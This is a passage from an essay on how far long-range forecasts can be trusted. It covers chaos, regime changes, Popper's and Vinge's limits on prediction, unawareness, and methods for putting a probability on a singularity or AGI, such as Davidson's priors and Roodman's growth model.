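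This happens because errors in this equation roughly double every week. An error of 0.005 that doubles seven times becomes 0.64, which is most of the possible range. The novice's 1,024 starting points allow for his imprecise measurement but not for his wrong equation, so all his forecasts can drift away from the truth together. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points, the novice's eight-week probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as bad as in the first example.

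Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were unsafe to bet on. Frigg and colleagues had the novice open a casino with odds based on these forecasts. The gamblers knew no more than he did and followed simple rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on outcomes with stated probabilities between 1/16 and 1/8. The casino began each of 2,048 simulations with £1 million, usually went bankrupt after a few rounds, and never survived more than 40.

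Frigg and colleagues think the problem is general, so they want anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model, one in which effects are not proportional to causes, to show first that small errors in its equations do not have such effects. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reject this demand. They agree that small differences between models sometimes matter enormously. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the main European weather model forecast that it would hit New York, while the main American model forecast that it would head out to sea. But climate scientists constantly make small changes to their models, and most have little effect on the results. Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the mathematics shows that such failures are typical. There is no natural way to measure the space of possible equations, so it is unclear what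 "almost all models" would mean. They conclude that people have to check case by case, which seems right.

These results do not carry over directly to societies, because the fish follow one fixed equation with one variable and nobody has anything like that for a society. Some facts about the future are surely sensitive to tiny causes, such as who will be born in 2100, which depends on countless chance meetings between now and then. The number of births depends on those meetings much less, because most of the accidents cancel out. A forecaster would need to know whether the date of a singularity is more like the identity of the people born or their number. One laboratory's decision could plausibly move the date by a year or two, but it is much less clear that it could move the date by a century. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has blamed chaos for the poor record of political forecasts, but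 Tarsney notes that in Tetlock's own data accuracy declined towards chance without reaching it.

A wrong model can ruin an economic forecast even when the system isn't chaotic. Müller and Watson took daily interest rates on US Treasury bills since 1954 and used each year of data to forecast the average rate over the following six months. A standard model that assumes rates return quickly to a fixed average gave 90% ranges that contained the outcome only 24% of the time. The ranges from their own cautious method, which allows for long drifts, contained it 85% of the time. They could detect the first model's failure because the data contain more than a hundred separate half-years, but we don't have records of nearly that many centuries to test century-long forecasts in the same way.

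### Changes of regime

Forecasters can be mistaken about the rules, and the rules can also change. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a break after which past data no longer apply. The chance of no break is 90% over the next decade but only 37% over the next century. If a range would contain the outcome 90% of the time without a break, its chance of containing the outcome a century from now is sure to be at least about 33%, but no more than that is certain. How often the range is right if a break occurs depends on what the break does, and past data do not contain that information.

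A rate of 1% a year may be too low. Pesaran and colleagues found five breaks in American dividends between 1872 and 2003, or about one every 26 years. At that rate, the chance of a century without a break is about 2%. But dividends may be less stable than other things, and five breaks are very few from which to estimate a rate.

Published ranges generally leave such breaks out. *Stochastic Forecasting of Labor Supply and Population* contains projections to 2060 with confidence bands based on 5,000 simulations, and states that the bands cannot account for major future breaks. The ozone hole is a physical example of what a model can miss. It appeared because manufactured chlorofluorocarbons reacted on the surfaces of polar clouds. Nabergall and colleagues point out that a model without those reactions would never have produced the hole, whatever its starting conditions.

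Some breaks make the future steadier than past data suggest. Müller and Watson imagined an economist in 1946 using growth since 1901 to forecast average growth over the next 46 years. The 67% range would have been 0.1% to 3.7% a year, and the actual average was 2.1%, close to the middle. Growth had become much steadier, and an economist who knew this in advance could have given a range of 1.3% to 2.4%. But in 1946 many forecasters expected a return to the growth patterns of the 1930s, so the wide range was more reasonable than it looks now.

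A forecaster who can describe a possible break can at least make a separate forecast for it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in each group was for the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. When the experts assumed that AI would soon surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, their forecasts rose to around 4%. None of these forecasts covers a century, but over 100 years the economy would grow about 12-fold at 2.5% a year and 50-fold at 4%. The average of past growth rates does little to help a forecaster choose between the two. Many such breaks come from new ideas, which forecasters cannot include in a model before anyone has thought of them.

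### Events that cannot be undone

The country in the first example could switch back, which is why its present government told us so little about its distant future. An irreversible event is different. If the hazard rate is h a year, the chance that the event has happened within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Hazard rate per year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
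| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Three people who believe in these three rates disagree widely about the next century and even more about the next millennium. After that their forecasts converge, and all three expect that the event will almost certainly happen eventually. It can therefore be easier to forecast whether an event will ever happen than whether it will happen by 2130.

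This depends on the hazard rate not falling towards zero. If it starts at 1% a year but halves every fifty years, the chance that the event ever happens is only about half. Another event could also happen first and prevent it. Suppose the hazard rate for a singularity is 0.3% a year, the rate for a disaster that would rule one out is 0.1%, and both stay constant. The singularity then has a 75% chance of coming first, and so of ever happening, and about a 26% chance of happening by 2130. If both rates are ten times lower, the chance of its ever happening is still 75%, but the chance by 2130 falls to 3%. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a singularity ever happening from the ratio of the two rates, but needs to know how large they are to estimate the chance by 2130.

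Waiting also provides evidence. Someone who considers the three rates in the table equally likely should reduce the probability of the highest rate from about 33% to about 16% after a century in which the event could have happened but did not. But this evidence comes slowly, and someone deciding what to do today does not have it.

### Geology and human behaviour

Many long-range forecasts depend on both nature and people, and people are often harder to predict. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) describes how the main source of uncertainty in projections of global temperature changes with the horizon. For the first 20 years or so, it is a mixture of the starting conditions and the differences between climate models. From 20 to 50 years ahead, it is mostly the differences between models. Beyond about 50 years, it is mostly how much greenhouse gas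 people will choose to emit, which better physics could not settle.

The contrast is sharpest at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government was considering burying its most radioactive waste. Some of this waste stays dangerous for a very long time. About three quarters of any plutonium-239, for example, would remain after 10,000 years. In 1992 Congress asked for scientific advice on a safety standard for the site, and the National Academy of Sciences responded with *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995).

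The committee concluded that scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, because the rock had been stable for so long. They could put bounds on how quickly the containers would leak and how water would carry the waste away, and on the probabilities and effects of earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and climate change. The existing general standard for such sites covered only 10,000 years, but the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for that limit, since the greatest risk to people might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years later.

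But the committee found that scientists could not predict where people would live near the site, what they would eat or where they would get their water. Nor could scientists estimate the probability that someone would drill into the waste during the next 10,000 years. They would need to know which minerals people will want, how they will look for them, and whether they will notice and repair the damage. The committee also saw no technical basis for forecasting how long warning markers and written records would last. Nobody can test these judgements directly, but the committee's reasons are specific and apply to many other forecasts about societies.

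The National Academy of Sciences recommended that regulators choose cautious but reasonable assumptions about how future people will live, based on present knowledge, and calculate the risk to those people. Once they had done so, the remaining uncertainty would be comparable to the uncertainty about the geology. For drilling, it suggested that regulators assume a single borehole through one canister down to the groundwater and check whether the site would still be safe enough, which doesn't require estimating the probability that anyone will drill.

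## Discoveries that cannot be foreseen

Whether anyone will drill into the waste at Yucca Mountain depends partly on what people learn in the next 10,000 years. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the whole of human history is unpredictable for a similar reason. His targets were thinkers such as Marx, who hoped to discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. The core of the argument is:

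1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that the search for one is misguided.

Few people would deny the first step. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and could not have known what farmers would later learn. A forecast can also add to knowledge and so defeat itself. As McDonough points out, capitalists could read Marx's account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

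But Popper claimed to rule out prediction only to the extent that knowledge influences the outcome, and it influences some outcomes more than others. For example, medical discoveries could enormously change the number of people over 100 in 2120, but everyone in that group was born before 2020, so the group cannot be larger than the number of people born before 2020 who are alive today.

Popper's reason for the second step, which is the decisive one, was that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An article in Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a future discovery would already have made it, so it would not be a future discovery. Popper also published a formal proof, crediting the technique to Alan Turing, but he expected many readers to doubt its significance.

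The contradiction arises only when someone predicts the content of a discovery. In 1926 a doctor could have predicted that a drug would one day cure pneumonia without knowing about penicillin. A forecaster can also predict how fast a field will move. Suppose mathematicians have a list of 40 unsolved problems, and each has a 5% chance of being solved each year, independently of the others. The forecaster can expect them to solve about 16 in ten years, and probably between 10 and 22, without knowing which ones or how.

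Popper's argument is also about knowledge, and assigning a probability requires much less than knowledge. If someone knew that mathematicians would prove a conjecture by 2100, they would already know that it is true. Someone who gives a proof by 2100 a 60% chance only needs to think the conjecture is at least 60% likely to be true. Similarly, someone who gives a singularity by 2150 a 30% chance must think it at least 30% likely that one is possible, but needs no view on how to build the machines.

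Broad forecasts can still go badly wrong. Tarsney's *Can we predictably improve the far future?* cites the physicist Albert Michelson's prediction in the 1890s that future progress in physics would come in the "sixth place of decimals". Quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade. Michelson's forecast was broad, but he misjudged how much was left to discover. The 5% rate in the example could be wrong for the same reason, since a new method might solve half the list in a year.

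### Laws and trends

Popper accepted some social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. Rozov, in *An Apologia for Theoretical History*, thinks Popper was still too strict, and suggests that historians look for stable combinations of laws of limited scope instead of one universal law. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, also thought Popper's critique went too far, and discussed how people can study the long-range future through claims that can be refuted.

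Astronomers make forecasts over very long periods. Sandberg (2020), in *Physical eschatology*, attributes this to strong theories and to systems that are relatively simple and free of disturbance. Human societies are neither simple nor undisturbed, but physics still limits what people can do. If relativity is correct, no message sent from Earth in 2126 will reach a star 100 light years away before 2226, whatever anyone invents. Physicists can test this forecast now by testing relativity.

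Masrani defends Popper in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an attack on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should largely determine what we do now. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that forecasting dangerous AI is harder than forecasting the climate but not a different kind of problem. Masrani answers that the two differ in kind because climate forecasts rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts extrapolate trends, which can stop. *The Population Bomb* wrongly predicted famines for the 1970s because its forecast assumed that population would keep growing while technology stood still.

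The distinction is useful, but climate forecasts need both laws and guesses about people. We can use physics to estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but not how much people will emit. For machine intelligence, we can't make even the first kind of estimate, since no known law gives the amount of intelligence that follows from a given amount of computing. This looks to me like a difference of degree, as Daniel said, though a very large one.

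A forecaster can also assume some yearly chance that a trend stops. Masrani could fairly ask where that yearly chance comes from, and there may be no good answer for a trend without close precedents.

But if Popper's second step rules out forecasts of dramatic change, it also rules out forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen. Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction, where AGI means, roughly, machine intelligence as general as a human's. Someone who says that we will not have AGI in the next 50 years is also predicting the growth of knowledge.

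### Vinge's prediction limit

People could understand Popper's unforeseen discoveries once somebody had made them. Vinge thought a singularity would be worse for forecasters, because minds greater than ours would be making the discoveries. He called it a point where "our old models must be discarded", and wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He was thinking mainly of minds that are better in kind, rather than minds like ours that run faster. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

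The economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of this claim in 1998. He pointed out to another participant that forecasting always gets harder as the horizon lengthens, whether or not there is a singularity. The claim that there is a wall is much stronger. If there were a wall in 2050, forecasting 2051 from 2049 would be harder than forecasting 2045 from 2026.

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, settled for the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found this hard to object to and was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge also ranked several scenarios by likelihood, while admitting that he had no business doing so. He ranked a very sudden singularity arising from widely distributed computing as most likely, and no singularity, because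 people never learn to manage complex software, as second most likely.

Even the weaker claim affects forecasts that have nothing to do with machines. Suppose a demographer gives a 90% chance that most people will live in cities in 2126 if there is no singularity before then, but has no idea what the chance is if there is one. Suppose also that the probability of a singularity before 2126 is 50%. If q is the unknown chance, the overall probability is

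0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q = 0.45 + 0.5q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer can be anything from 45% to 95%. The demographer could set q at 0.5 and report 70%, but that choice would not be based on any knowledge of cities after a singularity.

In general, the width of the range equals the probability of a singularity. The table shows the result for the demographer's forecast and for a disaster that has only a 0.1% chance of happening without a singularity.

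| Probability of a singularity before 2126 | Most people live in cities | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% to 90.1% | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| 10% | 81% to 91% | 0.09% to 10% |
| 50% | 45% to 95% | 0.05% to 50% |

Vinge's problem affects estimates of rare events much more than estimates of common ones. A sceptic who gives a singularity only a 1% chance can almost ignore it when forecasting where people will live, but not when forecasting the disaster, because the top of that range is eleven times the bottom.

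Any knowledge about life after a singularity narrows the range. If the demographer can argue that q lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and the odds of a singularity are even, the overall probability lies between 55% and 80%. It therefore matters whether Vinge's wall hides everything after a singularity or only some of it.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The demographer at least knows to ask about a singularity. Other possibilities have occurred to no one, or only in the vaguest terms. Philosophers call this unawareness. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) groups everything our known hypotheses leave out into a "catch-all", or "something else".

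Suppose a forecaster lists four possible main sources of the world's energy in 2126 and gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a source that nobody has imagined. If she reserves 20% for such a source and reduces the others in proportion, they become 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. If she reserves 50%, they become 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The first source is twice as likely as the third in all three cases, so she may be able to compare the known possibilities even if she cannot say how likely any of them is.

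To decide how much probability to reserve for outcomes missing from her list, a forecaster could collect old forecasts and count how often their lists omitted the true answer. If 10 lists out of 50 omitted it, 20% might seem reasonable. But she would need lists made about a century in advance, and would have to assume that the next century will be about as surprising as the last. The count also depends on how the lists divide the possibilities, since a list containing only "solar power" and "anything else" covers every case.

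Someone forecasting a singularity can use the same trick, because there either will or won't be one by 2150. This makes the list complete but doesn't help much with the probabilities, since the forecaster still has to consider how a singularity could happen or fail to happen, and some of those ways are unknown. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about dividing the future into ever finer categories. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million categories, and each still contains possibilities that nobody has considered.

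The hypotheses we know about are not representative of those we don't. People tend to think of hypotheses that interest them or that their friends discuss, and those who like to act may more readily think of ways that acting would help. DiGiovanni argues that we therefore cannot assume the unknown hypotheses resemble the known ones, or say in which direction they differ.

If there is a 1% chance of something outside the cases we know about, it can change the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point, by the same arithmetic as in the demographer's case. It can change an estimate of how good an action is by far more, because values are not confined to a range from 0 to 1. Suppose an action is worth 5 units in the cases we know about, which together have a 99% chance, and anything from −1,000 to +1,000 units in the remaining 1%. Its expected value is between −5.05 and 14.95,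 so we cannot tell whether to expect more good than harm from it.

DiGiovanni (2026) concludes in *Cluelessness* that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, has no justification on those grounds for preferring any action to any other. In an example with numbers invented for illustration, research on controlling AI could lower the chance of a lasting AI takeover by two percentage points or raise it by one, perhaps by making companies complacent. The conclusion does not affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. It concerns total consequences across the universe, so it does not show that a probability for one event in 2126 is meaningless.

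William MacAskill and Nate Soares have suggested that the unforeseen consequences cancel out, since we do not know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one such consequence should change our view of the others, so they no longer cancel out. This does not seem to follow, because the man who had not counted the balls in Knight's urn could reasonably start at 50% even though the first draw would change his credence. A better reply is that we already know of many ways in which good intentions have backfired, as if we had drawn many balls from the urn, and it is unclear what those cases imply about the consequences we have yet to discover.

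Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen possibilities, yet we do not usually consider ourselves clueless about them. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, and says that we should stop comparing two actions when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about details we cannot fill in. This test is sensible, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

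The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) produced more replies. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* proposes acting on the consequences we have some idea about and ignoring those beyond the point where we have none. DiGiovanni objects that we have some information about most of the troublesome consequences, but it points both ways.

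Another essay from the EA Forum event accepts that we should consider a range of probabilities, but argues that we can still reject some actions. Suppose two sets of probabilities are equally reasonable. Action A has an expected value of 10 on the first set and 0 on the second, C has 0 and 10, and B has 4 on both. Neither A nor C is better than B on both sets, but tossing a coin to choose between A and C has an expected value of 5 on both, so we can reject B. The calculation doesn't help us choose between A and C.

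## How a probability for a singularity is put together

Nobody can say which discoveries would lead to a singularity, so people who give it a probability usually do so without predicting them. They count how long researchers have been trying, extrapolate the growth of the world economy, or split the event into steps and guess the chance of each. All these methods mix evidence with assumptions, and the final number does not show how much it depends on either.

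### Counting years without success

The mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, can also be applied to something that has never happened. Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance p of producing a human-level machine, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years will also fail, so the chance of success within those m years is

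m/(n + m + 1)

If AI research began in 1956, the usual date, it has gone 70 years without success. The chance of success in the next 100 years is then 100/171, or 58%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) explained why this is too high. The report is about AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which hardly anyone would believe of an ambitious research project.

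Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is

1/(N + n/v)

The number v, which he calls "virtual successes", measures how resilient the starting estimate is. When v is small, a few failures reduce the estimate a lot. Davidson usually set v at 1, in which case the chance of success in the next m years is

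m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N at 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table shows how much the 70 years of failure matter for other values.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 100 years, judged in 1956 | Chance within 100 years, judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 8.6% |

Choosing 1 in 300 has the same effect as using Laplace's rule and pretending that researchers had already failed for 298 years before 1956. The answer of 21% therefore comes from 70 real years and 298 imaginary ones. With 1 in 1,000, there are 998 imaginary years, and the real ones have little effect on the answer.

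Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances, which took a median of 75 years, but the list contains only successes. His best data were on unsolved mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he thought these data the least relevant to AGI. He called all his arguments "fairly weak" and preferred a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

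The other inputs usually matter less at this horizon. Changing one input at a time moves the 21% estimate to 17% if v is 0.5, to 24% if the count starts in 2000, and to 16% if the chance that AGI is impossible was put at 20% in 1956. Measuring effort differently has a larger effect, at least over short periods. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power, because he expected the last two to grow quickly. After weighting these versions, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

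A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning in AI research and called the framework useless. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of independent attempts. He also simulated a project with several steps that researchers must finish in order. If both models gave the same chance of success in the first century, their yearly chances agreed to within a factor of about two after 50 years. This reasonably addresses worries about the shape of the model, but it does not help in choosing the first-year chance.

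A different comparison can change the probability by much more. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considered the objection that this is unlikely to be the most important century because there are so many centuries. Before considering any evidence about machines, the probability that it is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 if humanity's future is about as long as its past, and below 1 in 10 million if civilisation will last for billions of years. But someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that people will found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years should, again without such evidence, give each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens.

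### Extending the growth of the world economy

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of economic history into periods of steady growth. In a version revised in 2000, he estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Each transition made growth more than a hundred times faster. If the next one is similar, the economy will double every week or two.

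To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that the economy grows by a similar factor in each period. His preferred model gave 1976 or 1996 if industry lasts as many doublings as hunting or farming did, and 2072 if it lasts as many as the earlier growth of animal brains. Another way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and a simpler model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Three of these ten dates had already passed. Hanson tested the models using data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted the economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period of growth within a century.

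He reached a later date using a different method in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also from 1998. He modelled how much people save and the returns they earn, and found that the trend could lead to very fast growth in about a century and a half. He doubted that a single technology could cause this much sooner, because it would have to improve even the worst investments people make.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a smooth curve instead of separate periods. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his equation is

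growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B × today's growth rate) years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently meant the date as a joke, and population growth has roughly halved since its peak in 1968, as Open Philanthropy notes.

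Roodman added random shocks, so growth could in principle fail to explode. He estimated B at 0.55 and found a median date of 2047 for infinite output. The chance that output never explodes was about 1 in 10^69. The date depends on which data he used.

| Data | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
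| World output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
| World output per person since 10,000 BCE | by 6600 BCE |

Roodman thinks the model suits total output better than the other two series, so the last two rows deserve less weight. But even his preferred version fits recent decades poorly. With B at 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 implies the economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting the same curve from 3% growth, and ignoring shocks, moves the explosion to about 2080.

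Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman treats it as a sign that the model leaves something out. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, output shot up and then fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, which could mean a collapse as easily as a singularity. The tiny probability of no explosion also depends on the equation continuing to hold. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it has stopped applying could reasonably put the probability of no explosion near 10%, but that figure would not come from the equation.

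Similar data can also support a forecast of steady growth. In a second report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson points out that output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks one theory can explain both this and the earlier acceleration. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. After about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop. If AI systems can replace human workers and researchers, more output could pay for more of them, and growth could speed up again. If they cannot, growth may slow as the number of researchers stops rising. So anyone who uses this theory to forecast a singularity first needs to know whether machines can replace people.

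The early acceleration is also uncertain. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700. His range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady growth. Another commenter replied that if population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But he added that if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the implied growth is about 100-fold, which is much more plausible. An error of 50% in the population estimate for the year 0 could account for that difference.

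Modern data may not even show steady percentage growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by similar amounts each year, not similar percentages. If productivity grows by 1.5% this year and by the same amount every year after, it will be 2.5 times today's level in a century. If it grows by 1.5% every year, it will be 4.4 times today's level.

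### Multiplying the chances of several steps

Nielsen did not argue for a single probability for each of his three steps but asked what range a reasonable person could defend.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines within 100 years | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given such machines | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| A transformed world, given self-improvement | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
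| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

He set the limits because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to be more confident. Someone who gave human-level machines a 1% chance, for example, would be claiming to know of an obstacle that nobody had found.

A commenter worried that the same reasoning would give a sizable probability to any strange claim we know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen replied that we know enough to dismiss some of these claims. A teapot orbiting Saturn, for example, would have had to travel on one of very few spacecraft, whose engineers would have noticed the extra weight. This reply works for teapots, but it doesn't settle what to believe when we have no such knowledge. The limit of 10% depends on a judgment about how cautious people should be, and different people could reasonably choose 5% or 1%.

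The result also depends on the number of steps. Another commenter suggested adding a step in which the machines care about the physical world. If someone gives this step and the one after it 20% to 90% each, the lowest overall probability falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. Nielsen answered that splitting a step cannot change its probability, but this is true only if the forecaster gives the smaller steps higher probabilities to compensate. People who judge each step separately may easily forget to do so.

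Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give too low a figure for an event if the list of steps leaves out other routes to it. Vinge's definition included biological improvement of the human brain, and a third commenter pointed out that human-level software could transform the world without becoming more intelligent, since people could copy it and run it faster. Suppose the three steps have a combined chance of 12.5%, and there is a 10% chance that another route succeeds if they fail. The total is then 12.5% + 87.5% × 10%, or about 21%.

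Dependence between steps can have an even larger effect. Suppose there are three steps, and intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to engineer. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. The chance that all three succeed is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each one 50% and multiply them to get only 12.5%. This is too low because success at the first step is evidence that intelligence is easy to engineer, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%, and success at both raises the chance of the third to 89%. Success at one step can also make later steps less likely, for example if the first human-level machines frighten governments into banning further work.

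### Evidence from AI itself

None of these methods relies on a close look at what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He noted that nobody would use such a method to predict the release of the next iPhone if Apple had already announced the date.

For the next decade or so, direct evidence now matters more than these starting points. In 2021 Davidson calculated that if there were no AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. There was none by his definition, so a forecaster who followed the method would have lowered the estimate by as much as if AI had made no progress in those five years, even though it had improved greatly. Davidson now studies AI progress more directly. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article in which he argues that shortages of data will slow an intelligence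 explosion but not prevent one.

Suppose that, after studying current systems, someone gives human-level machines a 70% chance by 2050. The remaining 30% covers futures in which progress stalled. For those futures the forecaster could return to Davidson's formula, which gives a 16% chance of success between 2050 and 2126 if the first-year chance is 1 in 300. The total by 2126 is then 70% + 30% × 16%, or about 75%. A first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a total of 72%, and Laplace's rule gives 83%. The choice of starting point matters much less here than it did when the answers ran from 9% to 58%. Changing the 70% to 40% has a larger effect, lowering the total from 75% to 50%.

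Today's progress is much weaker evidence about the period after 2126 if no such machines have arrived by then. The trends that look promising now will have failed, probably because of an obstacle that we do not yet understand. A forecaster in 2126 would again have to rely on the number of years without success. The chance of success in the following century would then be 37% by Laplace's rule, 18% with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and 8% with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000.

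We also can't learn much from current progress about what would follow a singularity. Current progress is most relevant to Nielsen's first step, and it can be relevant to the second because people can measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The third step concerns a world run with the help of minds far beyond ours, and we have never observed such a world.

### Replacing one input

In 2021, two methods that Open Philanthropy had published gave very different answers for 2100. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists 20% from Davidson's method and about 80% from one that compares the cost of training AI with the size of the human brain. A reader who cannot tell which method is better can still test each number by replacing one input that the author had little evidence for with another value the author would accept as reasonable, then recalculating with everything else unchanged.

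The replacement value must be defensible, because an indefensible one can too easily change the result. A first-year chance of 1 in a million would reduce any of Davidson's results almost to zero, but he thought it would be hard to justify anything below 1 in 3,000. It is also best to choose the new value before seeing how it affects the result. If the result barely changes, that input is not the problem, but another input or the whole method may still be wrong.

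If the speaker who gave a singularity a 30% chance by 2150 used Davidson's formula, and human-level machines would be enough for a singularity, then the first-year chance must have been about 1 in 220. Starting the count of failed years in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the 30% only to 34%, so the date when AI research began matters little. The first-year chance matters more. With the 1956 start, 1 in 100 gives 42% and 1 in 1,000 gives 10%, so the speaker should be ready to explain why 1 in 220 is better than either.

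## What the record of long-range forecasts shows

A speaker who cannot explain why a first-year chance of 1 in 220 is better than 1 in 1,000 might instead point to a track record, since past success with such forecasts would give us some reason to trust the 30%. Tarsney has remarked that it is very hard to find accurate, non-trivial predictions made more than a century ahead, and fairly easy to find notable failures. But lists of famous hits and misses depend on who compiles them. A fair test needs a set of forecasts written down in advance, with probabilities, and all of them scored, whether or not they came true. The longest such forecasts by experts seem to cover 25 years.

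### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could learn from. Many forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, and the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to score it had to guess the actual number from figures for other years.

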